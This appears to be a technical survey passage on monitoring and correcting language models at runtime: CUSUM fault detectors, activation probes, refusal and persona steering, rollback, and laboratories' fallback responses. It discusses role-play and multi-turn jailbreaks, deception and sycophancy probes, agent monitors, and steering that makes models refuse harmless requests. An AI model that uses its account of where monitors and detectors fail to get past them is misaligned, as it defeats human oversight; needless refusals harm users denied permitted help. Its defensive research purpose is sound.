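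At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the new probe caught 35.55% more harmful exchanges than strong streaming probes. This gain is relative, so if the streaming probes caught 50% of harmful exchanges, the new probe would catch about 68%. The improvement was small in a separate test on chemical weapons. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a variant of AUROC that emphasises low false-alarm rates rose from 78.9% to 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points between training runs.

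Using eight windows also adds little protection against a single spike. Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens, so one spike raises 16 windows and can supply all eight of the highest. Its effect on the score is still limited by the averaging within each window, and the benefit of the new objective has to come from what the probe learns in training.

He and colleagues also found that the outputs of the attention and feed-forward steps were better inputs for a probe than the residual stream. In the chemical tests, the same measure was 6.6 to 12 points higher with feed-forward outputs. A designer who wants faster alarms may therefore gain more from changing the probe's input than from refining the alarm rule, but the study's measures all score whole exchanges and so don't show the effect on delay.

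### Accumulating evidence across turns

Some attacks spread a harmful request over several messages, each of which looks harmless. A detector that starts from zero with every message can miss the pattern. Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, run CUSUM across the turns of a conversation instead of across tokens. Before each reply, their system reads the activations at layer 19 of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and computes a risk score *r* between 0 and 1. It then updates

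*G*(*t*) = max(0, *G*(*t*−1) + log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) − κ)

where κ is the average of the logarithm in harmless conversations. If *G* is high but still below the alarm height, a small network simulates three more turns of the conversation eight times with messages from attacks and eight times with harmless messages. The system raises an alarm early if the two sets of simulations lead to very different values of *G*.

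On a benchmark with conversations of about five turns, the system caught 88.7% of attacks, on average 1.11 turns before the model's first harmful reply. It also raised false alarms in 7.9% of harmless conversations. When Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM, the false alarm rate rose to 13.8%, but the system caught 93.8% of attacks, on average 1.49 turns before the first harmful reply.

The paper concludes that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But raising the threshold on the version without CUSUM would also have reduced them, while causing more missed attacks and later warnings. A fair comparison would set both versions to the same false-alarm rate. The 7.9% false-alarm rate is also too high for a system that refuses to answer after an alarm, since it would end about one in 13 harmless conversations.

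The choice of κ may also cause problems in longer conversations. CUSUM needs a negative average step on healthy data, but subtracting the healthy average makes the average step zero. *G* then tends to rise over time, even if nothing is wrong. In the example with two bell curves, subtracting 0 instead of 0.5 would cut the average run length from more than 10,000 steps to about 100. This hardly matters over five turns, but it could cause many false alarms over 100 turns. Itkin instead subtracts the midpoint between the healthy and faulty averages, which makes the average step negative on healthy text.

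### Correlated scores

The run lengths calculated above assume that healthy scores are independent. Scores for neighbouring tokens usually aren't, because the tokens belong to the same sentence and topic, and each one's activations draw on those before it. Suppose that 1% of healthy tokens have a high score. If the scores are independent, three high scores in a row occur in about 0.05% of 500-token replies. If a high score is followed by another 90% of the time, three in a row occur in about a third of replies, even though the share of high-scoring tokens is still 1%.

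Smoothing adds to the problem. A single spike stays in a 16-token average for 16 tokens, so a CUSUM that adds up the averages counts the same evidence up to 16 times. A designer using CUSUM should either feed it unsmoothed scores or set its alarm height by measurement.

In Itkin's experiment, the correlation between the recurrent network's scores for neighbouring tokens was 0.94. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, while the formula for independent data predicts 5.9 and the standard correction for correlated data predicts about 126. The correction applies to detectors that take much longer to react than the correlations last. Here the correlations lasted about 22 tokens, so neither formula fits.

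*Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* shows how correlation between tokens' scores can undermine a false-alarm guarantee. Its detector adds up a score based on the model's uncertainty and on repeated text. In theory, a reply has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if, at every token, the expected healthy score given everything so far is no higher than a fixed baseline. The first version used a baseline of 0.15, but healthy scores averaged 0.23, and the detector raised an alarm on 93% to 95% of replies. Raising the baseline to 0.41, which 90% of healthy scores stay below, still left a false-alarm rate of about 20%. After a few high scores, the next one is likely to be high too, so a baseline that holds for most tokens fails during the runs of high scores that cause alarms. The detector also uses CUSUM's floor at zero, while the guarantee applies to a running product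 without that floor.

Xu and colleagues are more optimistic that the formulas for run length and delay remain good approximations when observations are correlated. They infer this from a proof that CUSUM-type detectors still find a shift in the average, provided the correlations are not too persistent. But the proof shows only that the detector eventually finds a shift, which is a weaker property than maintaining the intended run length. False alarms also do less harm in their application, since they only make the model answer before it has finished reasoning.

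The false-alarm rate can instead be measured on healthy replies. Itkin joins them into one stream, resets the detector after each alarm, and divides the number of tokens by the number of alarms. For a chatbot, it is more useful to restart the detector with each reply, as it would run in practice, and set *h* at a quantile of the highest *S* in each healthy reply, just like a threshold for whole exchanges. This works however strongly the tokens within a reply are correlated.

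Measuring the false alarm rate per reply takes a large amount of healthy text. If a new sample of 3,000 healthy replies produces no alarm, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 0.1%. Estimating a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value takes around 100 false alarms, which requires about 100,000 replies, or 50 million tokens at 500 tokens per reply. An assistant with a million exchanges a day produces that many replies in under three hours, but the designer must repeat the measurement after each model update.

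## Correcting the activations in place

After an alarm, the loop can edit the activations and let the model continue writing. The edit takes a few additions per token, so the user notices no pause. Earlier tokens stay in the text, including any invented case name. This is a reason to combine steering with rollback.

### Steering behind a gate

A vector that induces refusal, if added to every reply, makes the model refuse harmless requests along with the harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a gate in front of the vector:

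*x*′ = *x* + *g* × α*v*

Here *v* is the behaviour vector, which pushes towards refusal, α is the strength, and the gate *g* is 0 or 1. The gate depends on a condition vector *c* through the similarity

*s* = |*c*·*x*| / (‖*c*‖ × ‖*x*‖)

which is the cosine of the angle between the activations and the line along *c*. (The software also applies a tanh function, which alters the values somewhat.) The gate opens when *s* falls on the chosen side of a threshold θ.

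Both vectors come from contrasting examples. For *v*, the researchers combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or an agreement. For *c*, they used 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many ordinary instructions. They then ran a grid search over layer, threshold and side, and kept the combination with the best F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best combination was layer 7 and a gate that opens when *s* is below 0.048. Useful thresholds for Zephyr, another model, lay between 0.4 and 0.6, so each model needs its own search.

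The test used 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the share that each model refused.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, no gate | Harmful, gate | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, no gate | Harmless, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
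| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5, 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

Steering without the gate makes most of these models useless. Gated steering keeps most of the gain in refusing harmful prompts and raises the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at most 6.6 percentage points. The largest Qwen model, which already refused four in five harmful prompts, gained little from steering with or without the gate.

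The figures for Hermes also give a rough estimate of how well the gate detects harmful prompts. If it opens as often on prompts the model would have refused anyway as on the others, it opened on about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones. On balanced data, that gives a precision of 98%. If only one exchange in 10,000 were a fault, precision would be 0.5%, and an assistant with a million exchanges a day would wrongly refuse about 14,000 more of them to stop 64 more of its 100 faults. An F1 search on balanced data doesn't account for how rare faults are, so a designer would have to repeat it with realistic proportions.

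The test was also fairly easy. The harmful training prompts were variations on the benchmark that supplied the harmful test prompts, and the harmless prompts in both sets came from a general collection of instructions. A gate that responds to alarming words could do well on such data, as the probes Wang and colleagues examined did.

Lee and colleagues check the condition only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, the software adds the vector at every later token. This suits harmful requests, which are visible in the prompt. It would miss a fabrication that begins at the fortieth token of an answer to a harmless question. To catch that, the software would have to keep checking the condition as the model writes its reply.

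### Clamping to a normal range

A fixed steering vector makes the same correction however far the activations are out of range, while clamping measures the distance and corrects by that amount.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, apply it to a model's persona, the character in which it answers. They had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all convincing role-plays from the average over the model's default replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Low values along this axis often accompany trouble. In simulated conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, the models drifted towards the role-playing end, but they did not drift in conversations about code.

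With *v* as the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ as the lowest permitted value, the update rule is

*x* ← *x* − *v* × min(*v*·*x* − τ, 0)

Suppose τ is 10. If *v*·*x* is 7, the rule adds 3*v* and brings the value to 10. If *v*·*x* is 12, the rule changes nothing. Always adding 3*v* would also correct the first case, but it would push the second to 15. The rule makes the smallest edit that raises the value to τ, because any movement at right angles to *v* would make the edit longer without changing *v*·*x*.

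The paper calls the method activation capping, although here it sets a floor, τ. To choose τ, Lu and colleagues tested the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of values along the axis from 912,000 default and role-played replies. They also tested different sets of layers, since clamping helped only when applied to several layers at once. The 25th percentile worked best, on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

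The researchers tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with a harmful request. Harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary. Without correction, these jailbreaks succeeded in 65% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model, so after a 60% reduction about 26% to 35% would still succeed.

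To check for side effects, the researchers used 541 instruction-following tasks, 1,400 general knowledge questions, 1,000 mathematics problems and 171 tests of emotional intelligence. They found no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved scores. This result may be slightly overstated for two reasons. The researchers compared settings by adding up the percentage changes on the four benchmarks, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. They also used these benchmarks and the jailbreaks to pick the settings, so results on new tests would probably be worse.

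The clamping floor is set at the 25th percentile, which Lu and colleagues note is close to the average value of the model's own default replies. If those replies spread evenly around their average, the rule edits about half of them. This floor fits poorly with Anthropic's description of clamping as a light-touch method that intervenes only when activations leave their normal range. The rule does little damage because most of its edits are tiny.

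A floor calibrated on English suits other languages less well. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis separately in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B. The average default activations were above the English floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, clamping would alter the model's ordinary state, and the shift would be largest for those with the least text on the web. The axis also changes direction between languages. The cosine between the English and Swahili axes is 0.378, so a push of 1 along the English axis moves the activations only 0.378 along the Swahili one. Noise explains little of this difference, since two independent extractions in Swahili had a cosine of 0.886.

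Yoo and colleagues measured the position of the activations but did not measure the quality of clamped answers, so the harm to users is unknown. These also may not be false alarms. Models comply with harmful requests more readily in languages with little training data, and a default state nearer the role-playing end might be part of the reason. A separate floor for each language would stop the extra edits, but it could also mean treating a weaker state as normal.

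### Proportional, integral and derivative corrections

Clamping is a simple feedback law, a rule that sets the correction from the current error. Most industrial controllers use a PID law, which has up to three terms (proportional, integral and derivative).

The water tank from the section on fault signals loses a tenth of its contents at each step, so holding it at a level of 10 takes an inflow of 1 per step. A proportional controller sets the inflow by multiplying the error, which is the gap between the target and the actual level, by a constant called the gain. With a gain of 0.4, the tank settles at 8, where the error of 2 produces an inflow of 0.8 and exactly replaces the loss. It cannot settle at 10, because the error there would be zero and the inflow would stop. The remaining gap is called the steady-state error. A gain of 1.5 shrinks it to about 0.6, but the level then swings above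 and below its final value before settling. With a gain above 1.9, the swings grow without limit.

An integral term adds up past errors and supplies inflow in proportion to the sum. The sum keeps changing until the error is zero, and it then holds the inflow at the required 1. The integral term also causes overshoot. If the tank starts empty and the integral gain is 0.1, the level climbs to 11.6 before it returns to 10, because the errors added up while the tank was filling keep the inflow too high until errors of the opposite sign reduce the sum. A derivative term responds to the change in the error since the last step. It lowers the inflow while the error is shrinking fast, which can reduce the overshoot.

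Nguyen and colleagues apply the three terms across the layers of a transformer, so that layer *k* takes the place of time step *k*. The vector added at each layer is

*u*(*k*) = *K*<sub>p</sub> *e*(*k*) + *K*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> *e*(*j*) + *K*<sub>d</sub> (*e*(*k*) − *e*(*k*−1))

where *e*(*k*) is the difference between average activations on desired and undesired text, and the three constants are the gains. The paper proves that the first term alone, which is all that ordinary steering uses, leaves a steady-state error whenever a persistent disturbance acts on the layers, and that the integral term cancels the part of the disturbance that steering can reach. In a demonstration on a randomly initialised network with 150 layers, the error under proportional control levelled off above zero. The integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made the overshoot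 smaller. Working models often have only a few dozen layers, so they may run out of layers before the error settles.

PID steering reduced toxic text somewhat more than proportional steering did. On 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, an unsteered Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters produced toxic text 5.8% of the time. Proportional steering reduced this to 1.21% and PID steering to 0.72%. On a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the figures were 4.17%, 0.68% and 0.51%. The differences between the two methods are within the reported spread between runs, though a second measurement, with a language model as judge, showed a clearer difference. The Gemma model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%, and the Llama model's from 65.3% to 64.5%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by 9% and 6% on Wikipedia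 sentences.

However, Nguyen and colleagues calculate *e*(*k*) in advance, as an average over training prompts, so none of this feedback comes from the reply that the model is writing. In the version they used against toxicity, they calculate each layer's average after steering the earlier layers, which accounts for those corrections. The finished vectors are the same for every user, so a harmless reply gets the same push as one that is ten times as toxic as the average training example. In control terms, the designer uses a feedback law to compute a fixed correction, which then runs open loop.

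Clamping is the cruder control law, but it does use the current activations. A designer could combine the two ideas by replacing the average error with the current reply's distance from the healthy range, summed over tokens. That would create a risk of what engineers call windup. If steering cannot remove the error, the sum keeps growing and the steering keeps getting stronger, so industrial controllers limit the sum.

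### Whether the detecting direction can also correct

A probe's direction *w* can be the wrong direction for correcting a fault. Suppose one activation contains the fault signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so *w* = (1, −1). But the fault changes only the first activation, so the difference between average faulty and average healthy activations is (1, 0), and subtracting that difference repairs the fault exactly. A push along −*w* would also change the second activation, which was already correct.

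Logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the classes and will use noise-cancelling entries to do so. A difference of means leaves those entries out, but it includes everything that differs between the two sets of examples. If the deceptive examples happen to be longer, part of the vector represents length.

In October 2026, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* compared the two kinds of direction on one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It tested every direction as a detector and three for each behaviour as steering vectors. To make steering strengths comparable, it scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average healthy example to the average example of the behaviour.

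| Behaviour | Best detector on unfamiliar data (AUROC) | Direction with the strongest steering effect | Best layer for detection | Best layers for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, average over tokens (0.722) | Difference of means | 12 | 11–15 |
| Awareness of high stakes | Logistic regression, average over tokens (0.774) | Difference of means | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) | Difference of means, last token (0.879) | Logistic regression with learned attention | 19 | 6–10 |

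The steering effect in the table is the change in the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about a transcript, such as whether the assistant was deceptive, when the researchers steered the transcript's activations. For high stakes on unfamiliar data, a difference of means at strength 2 moved the answer by 1.34 times the normal gap between the classes, compared with 0.32 times for logistic regression. On one set of deception examples, logistic regression moved the answer in the wrong direction.

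For sycophancy the pattern reversed, perhaps because averaging over all tokens diluted the difference between the sycophantic and honest replies, which followed the same template and differed mainly in the last word. The best detector used only the last token, but the researchers did not try steering with its direction.

Steering changed the model's own replies much less than it changed the model's judgements of transcripts. Another language model graded the behaviour from 1 to 10 on unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, and the average grade was 1.67 without steering and at most 2.38 with it. The experiments also only pushed healthy examples towards a behaviour, whereas a loop has to push faulty replies away from one. The study leaves that for future work.

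With the layers in the table, a probe at layer 20 gives its score after layers 6 to 10, where the steering is applied, have already processed the current token. The loop can then either steer from the next token onwards or run the current token again from layer 6. If it steers from the next token onwards, the stored results for earlier tokens remain unsteered, and later tokens still draw on them through attention.

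### Tests of necessity and sufficiency

High detection accuracy shows that the activations contain information about a fault. Testing whether the model uses this information along *v* requires an experiment on the activations, and there are two basic ones.

A sufficiency test pushes healthy cases along the direction, *x* ← *x* + α*v*, and counts how often the fault appears. A necessity test removes the direction from faulty cases:

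*x* ← *x* − (*v*·*x*) *v*

with *v* again of length 1, and counts how often the fault disappears. Both need a comparison with random directions and edits of the same size, since any large enough disturbance changes what a model writes.

A direction can pass the necessity test and fail the sufficiency test, or the reverse. Suppose a model fabricates court cases only when it doesn't know the answer and is also inclined to answer anyway. Removing the inclination stops the fabrication, so the inclination is necessary, but it isn't sufficient, because adding it causes no fabrication when the model knows the law. If a model can instead reach a deceptive answer by two independent routes, pushing along either one is sufficient to cause deception, but blocking only one doesn't prevent it. Necessity matters more for a loop that corrects faults, though a failed necessity test is hard to interpret because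 later layers may rebuild what the edit removed.

Refusal easily passes the sufficiency test. Lee and colleagues' ungated vector raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmless prompts from 1% to 91.8%. Yoo and colleagues steered both ways along the Assistant Axis during a role-playing jailbreak in nine languages. Pushing towards the assistant end cut the share of harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%, while pushing away from it raised the share to 57.7%. An axis taken from the conversation's language had a slightly stronger effect than the English one, by an average of 2.1 percentage points when pushing away.

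More than one direction can pass a sufficiency test. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used three methods to obtain refusal vectors for two models. Vectors from different methods had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42, yet the circuits they worked through, meaning sets of connections between the model's components, overlapped by about 90% or more. A circuit identified with one vector also carried most of the effect of another. With a difference-of-means vector, roughly a tenth of the connections accounted for 85% of the steering effect.

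Cheng and colleagues also set 85% to 96% of a vector's entries to zero and kept most of its effect on refusal. Some of those entries may cause side effects, so a designer could try trimming a vector this way before lowering its strength.

### Observability and controllability

Control theory has separate names for being able to read a system's state and being able to change it. Take the linear system from the section on fault signals, with hidden state *h*, transition matrix *A*, input matrix *B* and measurement matrix *C*. If *h* has *n* entries, the system is observable when the matrices

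*C*, *CA*, *CA*², …, *CA*<sup>*n*−1</sup>

stacked on top of each other have rank *n*. A series of measurements then determines the whole state. It is controllable when

*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*B*

placed side by side have rank *n*, which means that some sequence of inputs can bring the system to any state.

Two separate water tanks, with a level sensor in the first and a pump on the second, have neither property, because the sensor cannot measure the second tank's level and the pump cannot fill the first. If a pipe carries water from the second tank into the first, the system gains both, because the second tank's level now affects the sensor and the pump's water reaches both tanks. If the pipe runs the other way, the system still has neither. With sensors in both unconnected tanks, an engineer can see the first one emptying but cannot refill it.

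In a language model, the probe corresponds to *C* and the steering vector to *B*. The rank conditions hold only for a linear approximation around particular activations, so they guarantee little about a whole reply, but observability and controllability still have to be established separately. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* describes a gap between reading and correcting, which an engineer would expect when a fault is observable but the actuator cannot affect it. Nguyen and colleagues' proof has the same limit, since their integral term does not remove any part of the disturbance that steering cannot affect.

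Controllability also sets no limit on the size of the input. A pump can run for longer to deliver a larger correction, but a steering vector strong enough to suppress a fault may also ruin the model's text.

### Strength, fluency and the cost of a false alarm

The October 2026 comparison also included a coherence grade from 1 to 10. For sycophancy on unfamiliar mathematics questions, the difference-of-means direction scored 9.21 at a strength of 0.5, 4.17 at 1 and 1.00 at 2. It changed behaviour most at a strength of 1, where the text was badly damaged. Logistic regression stayed near 8 at every strength but had hardly any effect on behaviour. A designer should therefore plot correction on faulty replies and coherence on healthy ones against strength, and compare directions at equal coherence.

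Small side effects of steering are easy to misjudge. Lu and colleagues found that switching to a faster software library alone lowered benchmark scores by 2% to 3%, so steered and unsteered runs have to use the same software. The measured side effects also depend on the benchmark. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports little or no loss on general knowledge and mathematics from its steering methods, but its lightweight versions lowered pass rates in coding and tool use. At the default strength, several of these versions also raised refusals of harmless prompts by 10 to 18 percentage points on tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals.

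The harm from a false alarm depends on how the edit changes a healthy reply. With a million exchanges a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the loop edits about 10,000 healthy replies a day. A vector as strong as the one for Hermes would turn about 9,200 of them into refusals. A vector that raised the refusal rate by 10 to 18 percentage points would cause 1,000 to 1,800 wrong refusals.

PID steering has no alarm to trigger it, so every reply is subject to its side effects. If a million exchanges a day were all questions like those in MMLU, a drop in accuracy of 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points would mean 8,000 to 18,000 more wrong answers a day. If the same vectors were applied only when a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raised an alarm, they would cause 80 to 180.

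These estimates treat false alarms as a random sample of healthy traffic. Steering may well make a model refuse a harmless question about malware more easily than a request for a recipe, so a designer should measure side effects on the replies that trigger the detector.

The threshold rule also explains why many unnecessary clamps are acceptable. It gave a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a fully effective refusal. Suppose that clamping corrects 60% of faults and that an unnecessary clamp does a twentieth of the harm of a wrong refusal. The required ratio is then 10 × 0.05 / 0.6, or about 0.8. Because this is below 1, clamping is worthwhile even for some activations that are more typical of healthy replies than of faulty ones.

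How long the edit lasts also matters. Lee and colleagues' gate stays open until the end of the reply, so a wrong decision at the prompt affects every token. Clamping stops as soon as the activations are back in range. A loop that steers after a token-level alarm could stop after a fixed number of tokens, such as 20. This limits the damage from a false alarm but may let a real fault resume. Stopping when the probe score falls is riskier, because the edit itself can lower the score.

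## Rolling back, refusing or switching to a fallback

Suppose the model starts to invent a court case at token 41, and a CUSUM detector with the 18-token delay calculated earlier raises the alarm at token 58. Steering can change the activations from token 59 onwards, but the invented name is already in the text. Because the model continues from that text, it may add a plausible court and year even when steered towards truthfulness. To remove the fault, the loop has to delete everything after token 40 and have the model write it again.

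### Rollback after a probe alarm

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, combine a probe, rollback and steering in a loop called Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking (FASB). They fit a linear probe to each attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step) and keep the 24 heads whose probes best separate true from false answers. The loop then works as follows:

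1. After each token, it averages the 24 probes' estimates of the probability that the answer is going wrong. Call this average *p*.
2. If *p* is at or below a threshold β, the model continues normally.
3. If *p* exceeds β, the loop deletes the last 10 tokens.
4. The model rewrites them and finishes the answer while the loop adds *r* = α*p* times each probe's weight vector to the output of its head.

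With α = 60 and β = 0.4, the strength *r* lies between 24 and 60, depending on the probes' confidence. The loop stops monitoring after its first alarm, so it intervenes at most once per answer and never switches the steering off.

The main test used LLaMA2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The score is the share of truthful answers times the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by declining to answer.

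| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 66.50 |
| Steering on every answer, fixed strength | 76.11 |
| Decision based on the question alone | 72.55 |
| Steering after an alarm, no rollback | 62.11 |
| Steering after an alarm, rollback, proportional strength | 80.56 |
| Steering after an alarm, rollback, fixed strength | 82.08 |

Rollback added 18 points. Fixed strength scored slightly higher than proportional strength on this measure, but proportional strength helped on multiple-choice questions (48.71% correct against 42.96%).

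Steering without rollback scored below the unmodified model, and Cheng, Gan and colleagues infer from this that steering after an alarm comes too late. That comparison is doubtful because the figures for the unmodified model may come from a different setup. When the team reduced α from 60 to 2, which leaves almost no steering, only 84% of answers counted as informative, against 99.5% for the unmodified model. With a threshold of 0.9, which the probes rarely reach, the score was 54.86. Steering without rollback scores 7 points above that, and rollback still adds another 18.

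The experiment also provides little evidence about repairing a long answer in the middle. At a threshold of 0.4, 304 of 407 alarms came within the first ten tokens. Since the loop starts monitoring at the tenth token, those rollbacks deleted everything the model had written. Two variants that always return to the beginning scored slightly higher than the standard loop, at 81.60 and 81.96. With the threshold set to zero, so that every answer triggered a rollback, the loop still scored 78.16. Using the detector to choose which answers to correct therefore added only about 2.4 points.

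### Choosing where to restart

In the opening example, deleting 10 tokens would not reach back to the start of the invented case. A designer can use measured detection delays to choose how many tokens to delete. If 90% of alarms come within 30 tokens of the fault's start, deleting the last 30 tokens removes the whole fault in those cases.

For each alarm, CUSUM also estimates when the fault started. The most likely start is just after the running total was last at zero. In the seven-token example from the section on timing, the total was last at zero at token 3, and the fault did start at token 4.

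*CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, July 2026) uses this estimate in a revision of the e-CUSUM controller, whose false-alarm guarantee failed. Like its predecessor, the new controller monitors token probabilities and repeated phrases, not activations. After an alarm, it finds the last reset of the running total, goes back another 64 tokens for safety, and deletes everything after that point. The model then continues with a lower sampling temperature, a penalty on repetition and a ban on the suspect phrases.

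On 500 mathematics problems with three random seeds, the controller raised the accuracy of a compressed model with 1.5 billion parameters from 54.73% to 56.40%, and the model generated 5.14% more tokens. The controller turned 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right answers into wrong ones. With random interventions, accuracy was 54.60%, though these occurred less than half as often as the controller's. On Omni-MATH, a harder set of problems, accuracy barely changed, from 16.67% without the controller to 16.60% with it.

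The evidence for using CUSUM to choose the restarting point is weaker still. In a comparison with one seed, always deleting 1,024 tokens gave 56.8%, against 56.2% for the full controller. Deleting tokens without changing the sampling gave 54.0%, less than the 55.2% for no intervention. A model that resumes under the same conditions can easily repeat its mistake, and if it always picks the most probable token, it will write the same text again.

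In code generation, one signal can determine when to roll back and another can determine how far. In *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) run syntax checks and tests after each line. A failed check triggers a rollback, normally to the line named in the error message. If that line is invalid or keeps failing, the loop goes back to the statement the model was least certain about. Most of the benefit came from the checks, with a smaller gain from uncertainty. Fabricated case law produces no error message, so the detector has to supply both signals.

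### What the loop must restore

A rollback has to restore the model's cache and the detector's state along with the text. Otherwise, attention will still draw on the deleted tokens' cache entries, and the detector's running total will stay at the alarm threshold and trigger another alarm at the next token. Ettifouri and colleagues restore the text, cache, recent features, phrase counts and detector total together.

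The loop can't take back text that a user has read, so *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the newest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer. A separate safety classifier checks the text every 20 tokens. If it finds a problem, the loop empties the buffer, rewinds the cache and tries again, up to five times. At 50 tokens per second, the buffer delays the first visible word by 0.8 seconds.

On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 12.28% of replies were harmful without intervention. Rollback followed by ordinary resampling reduced this only to 10.06%. In the best method, the model wrote a short self-criticism, beginning with an apology, into the emptied buffer before continuing. This reduced harmful replies to 4.53%, with little loss of quality compared with ordinary resampling.

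Hu and colleagues also compared allowing more attempts with using a longer buffer. The harmful share levelled off near 4.5% with more attempts but fell to about 1% with a longer buffer, which meant an average wait of 120 tokens. One likely reason is that a short buffer often does not reach back to the start of the fault, in which case more attempts cannot help.

Restoring the cache won't undo an AI agent's actions outside the model, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so these actions have to be checked first. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers of security agents to review each proposed tool call before it runs, pause doubtful ones for human approval, and block the call if no review is available.

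### Tolerating a fault or changing the structure

Rollback keeps the same model running, so if that model keeps failing, the designer needs a different structure. Control engineers distinguish passive and active fault tolerance. In passive fault tolerance, one fixed controller is designed to tolerate a set of expected faults. It needs no detector, so it has no detection delay or false alarms, but it always sacrifices some performance and doesn't cover unexpected faults. In active fault tolerance, a supervisor detects the fault and then adjusts or restructures the control system. This allows full performance when the system is healthy, but makes safety depend on the detector.

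Safety training and a permanent steering vector are passive in this sense, while switching to a fallback model after an alarm is active. Suppose the main model answers 90% of requests well and a safer, weaker model answers 70% well. Over a million exchanges, using the weaker model for everyone would produce 200,000 more poor answers than using the main model. Switching only after an alarm, with a 1% false-alarm rate, would add about 2,000. However, if the detector catches 80 of the 100 daily faults, the main model still handles the other 20.

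The fallback has to suit the fault. For misuse, a less capable model can work because it gives an attacker less help even if its own safeguards fail. But it may invent more court cases than the model it replaces, so a legal search tool or an admission that the system doesn't know would be a better fallback for fabrication.

### What laboratories do after an alarm

Anthropic and OpenAI have documented several responses to classifier alarms, mostly without specifying whether a probe or an external classifier raises them. However, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the company's defences against cyber misuse have included classifiers on activations since GPT-5.6.

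The simplest response is to stop the reply. Since the Claude 4 models of 2025, Anthropic's classifiers have been able to end a streamed answer partway through. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the refusals will continue until the developer removes or rephrases the message that caused the alarm, or clears the conversation.

Another model can also take over. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains how developers can send blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. If several agents work together, only the one that received the refusal switches models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a later version that picks the fallback by type of risk. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning have no recommended fallback, so the refusal stands. The user also gets a refusal if the fallback model is overloaded.

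If the answer is being streamed, the fallback model continues from the partial text so that the user doesn't see words disappear, but it then builds on a passage that may have triggered the alarm. If the answer is delivered all at once, the fallback model starts over without receiving the partial text.

Anthropic's own apps notify the user when the model has changed. The software developer Simon Willison reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had originally intended to make Claude less effective at some requests about developing language models without telling the user. After strong criticism, it switched to a visible fallback. Notifying users also helps the designer, because users can't report false alarms they don't know about.

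According to an OpenAI help page about GPT-5.6, OpenAI's system can hold a reply back while it runs an additional check, then either continue the reply or replace it with a notice that the content can't be shown. Users can retry with a weaker model. After many risky requests, the extra checks may apply to everything the account sends. In the API, OpenAI may suspend access temporarily. If a developer labels each customer's requests, OpenAI can suspend an individual customer, which it does only after human review and warnings. Without the labels, the whole organisation may lose access.

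For its Astra model, OpenAI added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. In ChatGPT and Codex, the monitor can pause a task until the user has reviewed the action, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI expects the monitor to interrupt some legitimate work.

### Matching the action to the evidence

The threshold rule compared one action with doing nothing. With several actions available, the designer has to decide when a stronger one is worth its extra harm. Let action A cause harm *C*<sub>A</sub> on a false alarm and stop a share *e*<sub>A</sub> of faults, and let B be more harmful and more effective. B is the better choice when

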